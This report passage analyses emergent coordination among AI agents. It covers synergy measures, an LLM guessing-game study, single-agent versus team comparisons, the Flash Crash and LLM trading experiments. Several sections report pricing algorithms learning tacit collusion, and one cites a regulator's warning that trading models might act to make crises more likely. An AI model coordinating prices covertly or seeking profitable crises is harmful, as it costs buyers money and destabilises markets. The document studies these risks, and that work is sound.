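A negative score doesn't rule out synergy either, because redundant information is subtracted up to n times. Suppose three agents share a persistent bit, and each also has a private bit that is redrawn at random at every step, with the constraint that the number of private 1s stays odd or stays even (their parity) throughout a run. A macro variable that records the shared bit and the parity gives 2 bits of information about its own future. Each agent gives 1, so the score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the parity information is purely synergistic. Riedl and Rosas call a negative score inconclusive and refer to a version that corrects for redundancy.

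Positive scores can mislead too. Suppose two agents never interact, each keeps its own random bit, and the macro variable is the sum of the bits. The sum provides 1.5 bits of information about its own future, and each agent provides 0.5 bits about the sum's future, so the score is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5. For ten such agents it is about +1.9. The agents don't influence each other, so the positive score comes from the evaluator's decision to add the bits. The evaluator can detect this with a null model that combines agents from different runs, because the score stays the same.

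| Two agents | Macro variable | Score | Score with agents from different runs | If the agents cannot affect each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits whose relation persists because the agents adjust to each other | Whether the bits differ | +1 | 0 | The pattern disappears |
| Separate persistent bits | Sum of the bits | +0.5 | +0.5 | Nothing changes |
| The same persistent bit, because one agent copies the other | Sum of the bits | −1 | +0.5 | The agreement disappears |
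| The same persistent bit, because both read one signal | Sum of the bits | −1 | +0.5 | Nothing changes |

The last two cases, copying and a shared signal, have identical scores before and after the agents are mixed. Only cutting the link between the agents can distinguish them, so the score cannot be the only test.

### A guessing game for groups of ten

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies these measures to a game that Goldstone and colleagues devised for people. In the main experiment, ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or what the others guess. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

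A group whose members all think alike usually fails. If the target is 64 and all ten agents guess 6, their guesses total 60. If they all move up to 7, the total is 70, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, for instance with four agents guessing 7 and six guessing 6.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. All three told the agents to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The plain prompt added nothing more. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The theory-of-mind prompt kept the personas and told the agents to think about what the others might guess. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to reason about what others think.)

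When the practical score used the group's error as the macro variable, 3.5% of the groups differed significantly from shuffled data at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. A test that pools the evidence from all groups was still highly significant, which can happen when many groups deviate slightly in the same direction or a few p-values are extremely small. After correction for bias and time trends, the typical score was above zero under all three prompts, but the evidence was much weaker for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02) than for the plain prompt (p below 10<sup>−15</sup>).

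Riedl also measured synergy between pairs of agents, using their joint future instead of a macro variable. This test was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups. The combined guesses of three agents reliably carried information about the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups, and the third agent added little beyond the best pair. Riedl interprets this as stable but informationally redundant alignment with the group's overall feedback. The theory-of-mind groups therefore showed the clearest coordination but were the least likely to show significant pairwise synergy.

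The prompts did not significantly change how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl argues that a group needs both a common aim and different roles. A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved performance by raising synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

The experiment used several null models. One swapped the guesses among the agents within each round, which preserves the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Another moved blocks of rounds in time to disrupt how agents respond to one another. A third consisted of simulated agents that follow the midpoint rule mechanically. Groups of these agents mostly oscillate and win only when the target is divisible by the size of the group.

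The choice of null model reversed the result in one check. Riedl had sorted the guesses into two categories, high and low, because the games are short. With three categories and a correction for steady trends, the plain and persona groups passed the pairwise test and the theory-of-mind groups clearly did not (p = 0.991). When the mechanical agents were the baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups passed (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this baseline stricter and attributes the earlier failure to sparse data. That may be right, but the result is still tentative because it depends on the null model.

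The prompt told each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Complementary roles may therefore partly reflect this instruction, which makes them weaker evidence of a pattern that arises only from interaction. The effect of the personas is easier to interpret because they don't mention coordination. Personas increased the number of groups whose members behaved in consistently different ways, and which personas a group received made no detectable difference.

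Tests with four other models produced broadly similar evidence, with exceptions. Groups of the small Llama 3.1 8B won only 5.5% to 14% of their games, and their results on the practical score were mostly weak. Qwen3, which reasons at length before it answers, often got stuck trying to reconcile the midpoint rule with feedback that depended on agents it couldn't see. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess when in doubt.

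The experiment shows that ten language models can affect each other through only the feedback "too high" and "too low". Ten agents are probably no better at the task than one, and Riedl does not claim that they are. A single agent that guessed the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time.

### Comparing a team with one agent on the same budget

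Developers often claim that a team of agents outperforms one, but much of the apparent gain may come from extra computation. If an agent solves a problem 30% of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one solution 83% of the time. With a checker that can recognise a correct answer, five agents that never interact will therefore look far better than one. A fair test compares the team both with one agent given the team's whole budget and with the same number of agents working separately. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) frames the choice as scaling up a single agent or scaling out across many. Since extra computation brings diminishing returns for a single agent, scaling out can sometimes be the better use of the budget.

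Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of this kind in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four team designs in 260 configurations, across six benchmarks and three model families, with the same tools and the same limit on total steps. In independent teams, the members worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In centralised teams, one agent directed the others. In decentralised teams, the members debated. Hybrid teams combined direction with some debate.

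The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. But independent teams, whose members exchanged no messages, gained 57% over single agents, which works out to a score of about 55%. So about 20 points of the centralised teams' 28-point gain came from dividing or repeating the work, and at most 8 came from communication between agents.

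On Plancraft, a test of planning in Minecraft, every team design did worse than a single agent. The single agent scored 56.8%, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages about these tasks.

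Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralised teams 4.4-fold. These figures are log-based estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

From all 260 configurations, Kim and colleagues derived a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent gets more than about 45% of a task right. When they checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, note that the check used only 20 tasks per combination and compared the single agent with the best of the four teams, which favours the teams. They add that the statistical effect behind the threshold doesn't hold after one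 of Kim and colleagues' own corrections, and that Kim and colleagues offer the rule as practical guidance rather than a universal law.

Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service in a preregistered study of about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers. The single agent had no token limit, and its token use determined how much text the team could generate in each conversation, including hidden reasoning. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was 28 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two combinations where the rule predicted a benefit, the team did worse by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens.

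These results are evidence against one team design more than against teams in general. The planning agent never saw the tools' specifications, and another agent failed to carry out about three quarters of the planner's orders for database changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose this as a departure from their plan and did not rerun the full experiment with a fix. The results also depended on the simulated customer. In the combination that tied, switching to the benchmark's usual simulator gave the team a 10-point advantage.

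There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a team whose members pass each other messages M, all derived from a body of text C that a single agent could read in full. If Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

because processing a text cannot add information about the answer. An ideal reader of C could always reproduce the messages and then do whatever the team would have done. The argument doesn't apply if the single agent reads C badly, as language models often do with long or cluttered texts. It also leaves out teams whose members collect new information from different places.

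Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team equal budgets of reasoning tokens on questions that require several facts. The single agent was best, or statistically indistinguishable from the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which allowed almost no reasoning. They also found that equal budgets are hard to enforce. Google's Gemini 2.5 models showed much less reasoning in a single call than their budget allowed. A team's several calls produced more, so teams could get more reasoning out of the same nominal budget.

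Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, replaced teams of agents with a single agent by turning each member's role into a skill, a written procedure that the agent can select and follow. For example, a team of three that broke down a mathematics problem, solved it and checked the result became one call to GPT-4o-mini with three labelled stages. Accuracy fell from 94% to 92% on school mathematics, rose from 84% to 88% on questions that combine several facts, and stayed at 100% on programming, where the test checked only that the code was syntactically valid. The single agent used about 54% fewer tokens on average. Separate agents were evidently unnecessary for these tasks.

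The replacement also has limits. With up to 20 skills to choose from, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the right one more than 90% of the time, but with 200 skills accuracy fell to about 20%. Similar skills caused much of the trouble. There were no errors with 20 clearly distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18% to 30% when the 20 skills were ten pairs of similar ones. Grouping the skills into categories helped. Both models are old, so the exact limits have probably changed.

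Li argues that one agent can faithfully stand in for a team only if the members' exchanges can be put in sequence, everything they act on is in a shared history, and they all run the same model. This excludes teams whose members sample independently, hold private information, have opposing aims or differ in ability. Li also excludes debates, but this is less convincing when two copies of one model take turns on a shared transcript, since a single model could write both sides. In a market, however, traders act at the same time, hold private information, run different programs and compete. A finding that one agent can replace a developer's team is therefore weak evidence of what happens when agents with different owners interact.

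## Tracing a market crash to the interaction of trading programs

Because nobody can rerun a real market with its traders kept apart, someone investigating a crash has to start from the records of orders and trades, work out which programs responded to which others, and judge whether prices would have fallen as far without those responses. The best-documented case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. According to *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, with no news that could explain it.

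The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They traced the fall to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth about $50,000, and its price moved in steps, called ticks, of about 0.025%. The E-mini trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) through an electronic order book, a list of buy and sell orders that no one has accepted yet. If the book holds few buy orders, even a modest sale can push the price down sharply.

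### From one sell program to the whole market

Worrying economic news from Europe had already unsettled prices. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

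Volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program tries to sell 900 in the next minute. If volume triples to 30,000, it tries to sell 2,700. New buyers may have caused the increase, but volume also triples when the same contracts change hands three times as often.

A simple model gives an idea of how strongly this loop can feed itself. Let V<sub>t</sub> be the volume in minute t, B the volume that would have occurred anyway, and m the number of times each contract sold by the program changes hands within the minute, counting the program's own sale. Then

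V<sub>t+1</sub> = B + 0.09 m V<sub>t</sub>.

If every buyer keeps the contracts (m = 1), volume settles only about 10% above B. With m = 5 it settles at 1.8 times B, and with m = 10 at 10 times B. Above m = 11.1, volume grows every minute until the program has nothing left to sell. The model ignores prices, and nobody knows the true value of m, but it shows that the 9% rule is fairly harmless unless other traders keep passing the contracts on.

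High-frequency traders did pass the contracts on. Their programs trade within fractions of a second and hold small positions briefly. They were among the first buyers, but between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, according to the CFTC and SEC, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. That trading raised the sell program's quota by about 2,400 contracts, twelve times the number the high-frequency traders had added to their holdings.

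Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap futures while selling shares, or funds that hold the S&P 500 shares. By 2:45:28 the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the CME stopped trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop orders, which trigger once the price reaches a set level, would move the E-mini by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not complete trades, and an auction then set the reopening price. Prices stabilised and soon began to rise. By 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the fall.

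Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Small investors' stop orders became sell orders as prices dropped, and few buyers remained to meet them. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

The sell program kept running until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while prices were rising. Because the program followed the same rule during both the crash and the recovery, the difference between them has to come from how other traders responded.

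### What the high-frequency traders contributed

Regulators' records identify the account behind every E-mini trade, so researchers could check whether the fastest traders had behaved unusually. In *The Flash Crash*, a different paper from the one by Aldrich and colleagues with the same main title, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classed accounts as intermediaries if they bought and sold all day while holding little. They called the sixteen most active intermediaries "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". They sorted the intermediaries using only data from 3 to 5 May, before the crash, so an account that behaved differently during the crash stayed in its category.

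Kirilenko and colleagues then related the change in each group's holdings in each second to price changes in that second and the twenty before it. They tested whether this relationship differed from normal during the fall. It clearly did for the Market Makers, but for the High Frequency Traders, all but one of the relevant coefficients showed no significant change.

The intermediaries' holdings also show how little of the selling they could absorb. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought, and the intermediaries could have taken less than a fifth of that. Kirilenko and colleagues found that traders who move in and out of larger positions, probably including many arbitrageurs, took most of the imbalance in the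 minutes before the crash. That fits the regulators' account of how the selling reached the stock market.

This evidence counts against a malfunction or sudden change of strategy in the high-frequency programs, but it does not rule out the programs as a cause. In normal trading, they tended to act just before prices moved. They accounted for 34% of the buying that accepted existing sell offers, but 58% of the last 100 contracts of such buying before the best offer price rose. Trading just ahead of a small price move causes little trouble on an ordinary day. When buyers are scarce, it can use up the few orders that a slower seller needs. A 2014 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The later version makes the narrower claim that their behaviour did not change.

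The data cover only completed trades, so they do not show how many buy orders traders withdrew before anyone accepted them. The fall also lasted just over 800 seconds, and failing to detect a change in such a short period does not prove that nothing changed.

In *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that cross-market arbitrage broke down, so a seller in one market had to rely on buyers in that market alone. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they add that the stocks in which arbitrage broke down first were also the first to crash. Arbitrage may therefore have spread the selling while it worked, and its breakdown may then have cut sellers off from buyers in other markets.

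### The case against Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with manipulating the E-mini. His method was spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone accepts them. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, citing his cooperation in identifying other market cheats.

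A federal court described his method in *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016). A program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, usually starting at least three or four ticks above the best offer. It moved the orders with the market, on average within half a second. They were close enough for other traders to see but far enough away that hardly anyone could accept them. Many automated systems treat a surplus of sell orders as a sign that prices will fall, so they sell.

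On the day of the crash, Sarao's program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, but those orders resulted in trades of only 81 contracts. The CFTC's announcement, *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), values the orders at $170 million to over $200 million, or 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book. The court found that these orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers. Sarao accepted the findings in a settlement, so they were never tested at trial.

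The timing is more consistent with Sarao's orders contributing to the crash than with their causing it alone. His program cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, though they may have driven buyers away by then.

The program's usual effect also suggests that spoofing alone doesn't explain the crash. Sarao switched this program on 3,653 times between 2010 and 2015. While it ran, typically for about seven minutes, the price fell by a little over one tick on average. The E-mini fell by more than 5%, or about 200 ticks, between 2:41 and the pause. Spoofing could have had a larger effect than usual in a nervous market with few buyers, but in that case the state of the market, including the other programs, is an essential part of the explanation.

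Aldrich and colleagues analysed the whole order book to the millisecond and considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They found the data consistent with the regulators' account of a large sell order arriving in a fragile market. Because their data included unexecuted orders, it provides stronger evidence on spoofing than the trade records that Kirilenko and colleagues used. Their finding is still compatible with the CFTC's more modest claim that Sarao made the imbalance worse.

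### Telling one bad program from ordinary programs interacting

On 1 August 2012, a failure in a single program made the American trading firm Knight Capital start buying and selling shares by mistake. The SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, traced the error to a technician who had not copied new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function the firm had since abandoned. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on that function, which no longer checked how many shares it had already traded.

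Knight's system was supposed to fill 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, it made roughly 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, and the firm lost over $460 million. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Other traders bought from Knight and sold to it, and some share prices moved by more than 10%, but an investigator can explain why Knight kept sending orders without considering those traders' behaviour. The faulty server would still have exceeded its limits if it had been tested on a recording of an ordinary morning's trading. The fund company's program would have passed the same test, because it would have sold 9% of the recorded volume, as its owner intended.

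| Question for the investigator | Knight Capital, 2012 | Flash Crash, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program break its own instructions? | Yes, it keeps trading after the customers' orders are complete | The sell program follows its 9% rule |
| Would a replay against recorded prices reveal the problem? | Yes | Probably not, because recorded traders cannot respond to the sales |
| Do other programs' responses change the size of the event? | They affect prices and Knight's losses, but don't cause the excess orders | Yes, they increase volume, remove buyers and spread the fall |
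| What ended it? | Knight disabled the faulty system | A pause in trading, with the sell program still active afterwards |

The recording is a null model here. To test the interaction, an investigator needs a simulation in which other traders can react. The investigator could then reduce the high-frequency traders' share, slow the sell program or remove the spoof orders, and see how far prices still fall. The result depends on assumptions about how each trader would have responded, so the simulation should also reproduce ordinary trading days.

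The Flash Crash is best read as a population-level event with an identifiable trigger. Without the fund company's sale, the crash would probably not have happened at 2:45 that afternoon. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, the cause that day was therefore not structural, since one actor could have prevented the crash. But US government bonds had a flash event in October 2014 and sterling had one in October 2016, both without that seller. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Sarao probably made the crash worse, but the evidence doesn't support treating him as its main cause.

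### Thousands of smaller crashes

Rare disasters are hard to study statistically, so some researchers have looked for small ones. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US stock prices from 2006 to early 2011 for very fast moves. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row within 1.5 seconds and fell by more than 0.8%. A spike was an equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

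The number of events rose sharply at durations too short for people to respond, and the distribution of their sizes also changed. Johnson and colleagues explained this with a model in which many programs choose from a few strategies. Only programs can act that quickly, so many of them end up on the same side of the market at once, which this report calls herding.

The events are real, but their explanation is much less certain because the price data don't show who traded. A single large order that accepts every waiting offer in quick succession can produce ten upward ticks. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed many such moves on an order type that lets a trader sweep through one exchange's book without first checking for better prices deeper in other exchanges' books. If they are right, a large share of the 18,520 events reflects a market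 rule and individual orders. Finding the cause of a given event would take account records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used.

### What a pause can and cannot do

The five-second trading pause in 2010 is the closest thing to an experiment in this episode. The exchange changed how the programs could interact without changing the programs, and the fall stopped. This supports the interaction account but doesn't prove it, since prices might by then have dropped far enough to attract buyers anyway. The market also recovered only partly at first. According to CFTC staff figures reported by FIA, the futures industry's association, the gap between the best buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but the number of waiting orders stayed much lower than before.

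Circuit breakers are rules that stop or limit trading after a large price move. US exchanges introduced them for individual stocks within weeks of the crash. They later added price bands, which block trades too far from a stock's recent average price and trigger a longer halt if the price doesn't return within 15 seconds. Separate rules halt the entire stock market when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020.

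Circuit breakers can also add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. When some of the shares a fund holds stop trading, arbitrageurs can't easily tell what the fund is worth, so they are less willing to correct its price. Halts that protect each security separately may thus weaken the arbitrage that normally keeps a fund's price in line with the value of its holdings.

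A trading pause helps only if it gives people with a different view time to enter the market. In 2010, investors who weren't trading through fast programs eventually judged that prices were too low. If most traders consulted the same model, they might all still hold the same view after the pause.

### Language models as traders

Experiments with language models have tested several kinds of herding, with mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on copying, with language models as the traders. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and follows the crowd is herding. The models relied on their own hints more than people do, so they herded less. They could be led to herd when it was the rational choice,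 if the instructions explicitly told them to maximise profit.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning and colleagues (2025) put models into a laboratory market known for producing price bubbles among human participants. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value and produced only weak bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

These findings are compatible because traders can herd without copying each other. If thousands of traders give the same news to the same model, they may all sell at once even though the model ignores what other traders are doing. The Federal Reserve experiment gives each trader a different hint, so it provides little evidence about this danger. The lower variety that Henning and colleagues observed is more relevant and less reassuring.

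Instructions can also make trading programs behave alike. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with a working order book and gave models roles such as value investor, trend follower and market maker. The models followed their roles closely, and the market showed both sensible pricing and bubbles. This makes the prompt an important source of risk, because firms that write similar prompts may get similar trades. A useful next experiment would hold the news constant, vary only how many traders share a model or a prompt, and measure the effect on total orders.

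Regulators have warned that AI could create the same danger. The Financial Stability Board (2024), in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that widespread use of common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated, and so amplify stress. It also listed dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, warned that firms could take similar positions and then act alike under stress. It added that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.

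These warnings are projections, and the experiments took place in simulated markets. Adoption figures suggest that full autonomy was still rare when the warnings appeared. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of firms used some form of AI, but only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2% figure covers every financial use, from fraud checks to customer service, so it doesn't measure trading specifically, and it is now two years old.

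The Flash Crash confirms one part of the projected mechanism, that ordinary programs can turn a large sale into a market-wide fall within minutes. But those programs differed from one another and had different owners. Whether language-model traders would be more dangerous depends on how similarly they act in the same situation. A regulator could measure this before a crisis by giving firms' systems identical market scenarios and comparing the orders they would place.

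## Detecting tacit coordination among pricing algorithms

Tacit coordination here means that sellers keep prices high without any agreement or message between them. Pricing programs that do this can cost buyers money for years in a calm market, whereas trading programs can do damage in minutes. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it matters whether software can keep prices high without one.

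High prices alone don't prove coordination. Costs may be high, or a program may never have found a lower price that would earn it more. An evaluator has an advantage over someone investigating a crash, because the evaluator can put pricing programs in a simulated market and rerun it with one thing changed.

### The test in order

Most of the experiments use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, each unit costs 1 to supply, and both sellers set their prices at the same time in every period. If A = e<sup>4(2 − price)</sup> measures how attractive an offer is, then

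sales of seller 1 = A<sub>1</sub> / (1 + A<sub>1</sub> + A<sub>2</sub>),

where the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing.

The evaluator first computes two benchmark prices. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both sellers would charge. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925 for this market. By the formula above, each seller earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price.

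The next step is to let the programs run until their behaviour settles, and measure where profits lie between the benchmarks:

profit gain = (observed − competitive) / (monopoly − competitive).

If each seller earns 0.32, the gain is (0.32 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22) = 83%. A gain of 0% means that the sellers earn what they would under competition, and 100% means that they earn as much as a perfect cartel.

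The profit gain can mislead because profits also fall when prices rise above the monopoly level. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version of the market with four sellers and a monopoly price of 2.05. If all four charge 3.00, the gain is about −40%, even though buyers pay far more than a cartel would charge. The evaluator should therefore report prices alongside the profit gain.

The last step is to force one program to cut its price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925. If one cuts its price to about 1.66, it earns 0.41 in that period instead of 0.34, and its rival's profit falls to 0.20. Economists usually explain that sellers resist this temptation because they expect punishment, in which the rival also cuts its price for a while and the first seller loses more than it gained.

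How much the sellers value the future decides whether the threat works. The discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, work out the case in which any cut leads to competitive prices for ever. High prices then last only if, for both sellers,

δ ≥ (profit from cheating − collusive profit) / (profit from cheating − competitive profit).

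With the figures above, the threshold is (0.412 − 0.338) / (0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39.

In the test, one program is forced to cut its price for a single period while the other follows its learned strategy. If the two are tacitly coordinating, the other program should cut its price too, the first should lose more from the cut than it gains, and prices should then return to their old level. If the other program doesn't react and the cut is profitable, the first program had kept its price high because it hadn't learned that a lower one would earn more.

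### Q-learning programs that punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues tested programs that use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation, here the two prices of the previous period, and a column for every price it could charge now. Each entry, called Q, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

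new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation).

In the main experiment, the learning rate α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If an entry is 6.00, the period's profit is 0.30 and the best entry in the next row is 6.20, the new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 5.89) = 6.03. The program chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the highest entry. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Learning is slow because each period changes only one entry.

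Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. They stopped a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. At mid-range settings, sessions lasted about 850,000 periods on average. Profit gains ranged from 70% to 90% depending on how the programs learned and experimented, and averaged 85% in the main experiment. The average fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Up to about 12 percentage points of such a gain can be an artefact, because the 15 allowed prices did not include the exact competitive price.

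The rival program clearly punished the forced price cut. When both programs had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The program forced to cut lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not happen if prices were just drifting back to their resting point.

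The same learning rule also produced nearly competitive prices when punishment was impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish anyone, and they earned little more than the artefact alone would explain. Programs with memory but a discount factor of 0.35 gave too little weight to future profits for punishment to deter them, and their profit gain was 16%.

Calvano and colleagues also gave each trained program a new partner from another session, much like the null model that combines agents from different runs. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. With further training, it recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The programs had mostly learned a convention with one particular partner. This is good evidence of population-level emergence, since neither program could reproduce the high prices with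 just any competitor.

### Slow, mistaken and identical learners

The programs need 850,000 periods to finish learning, which is about eight years if sellers change prices every five minutes and more than 2,300 years if they change them once a day. Calvano and colleagues accept that time is an open problem, but reply that prices start to rise long before learning is complete and that firms can train their software in simulations. Their rematching experiment weakens the argument about simulations, because a program trained against one partner has to learn again with the next.

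*Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, objects that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6% of the same profit today, so the benefits of coordination come far too late to matter to the discounted profit the program maximizes. A firm that changed prices every few minutes would discount much less per period, but Q-learning works badly when the discount factor is very close to 1.

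High prices can also come from failed learning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a market with identical products where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a method called UCB had reached competitive prices. Two UCB programs stayed near the highest allowed price only because neither learned that it could earn more by undercutting the other.

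Calvano and colleagues' result largely holds up against this objection, because the price cuts they forced were unprofitable. At most settings, the programs also earned within 0.5% of what they would have earned by responding optimally to their rival. But in the main experiment, both programs ended up responding optimally to each other in only about half of the sessions.

The dependence on identical learners is more serious. *Artificial Collusion* points out that the competitors must all use the same algorithm, settings and set of prices, and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms that algorithm. This suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement, and the coordination would then no longer be tacit. Calvano and colleagues found a gain of 71% even when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, but both sellers still ran the same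 kind of program. The paper leaves markets with different kinds of program for later research.

The experiment therefore shows that interaction alone can produce a working system of punishment, but it is weak evidence that the pricing software in actual shops develops one.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence is hard to collect because firms rarely disclose what pricing software they use. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) therefore inferred which German petrol stations had adopted such software from abrupt changes in their pricing, such as in how often they changed prices and how quickly they reacted to a rival. According to Lee's summary, margins in local markets with two stations rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had.

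If the software merely made a station better at pricing, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited. A rise only after both stations adopt it is consistent with an effect that depends on how the two programs respond to each other.

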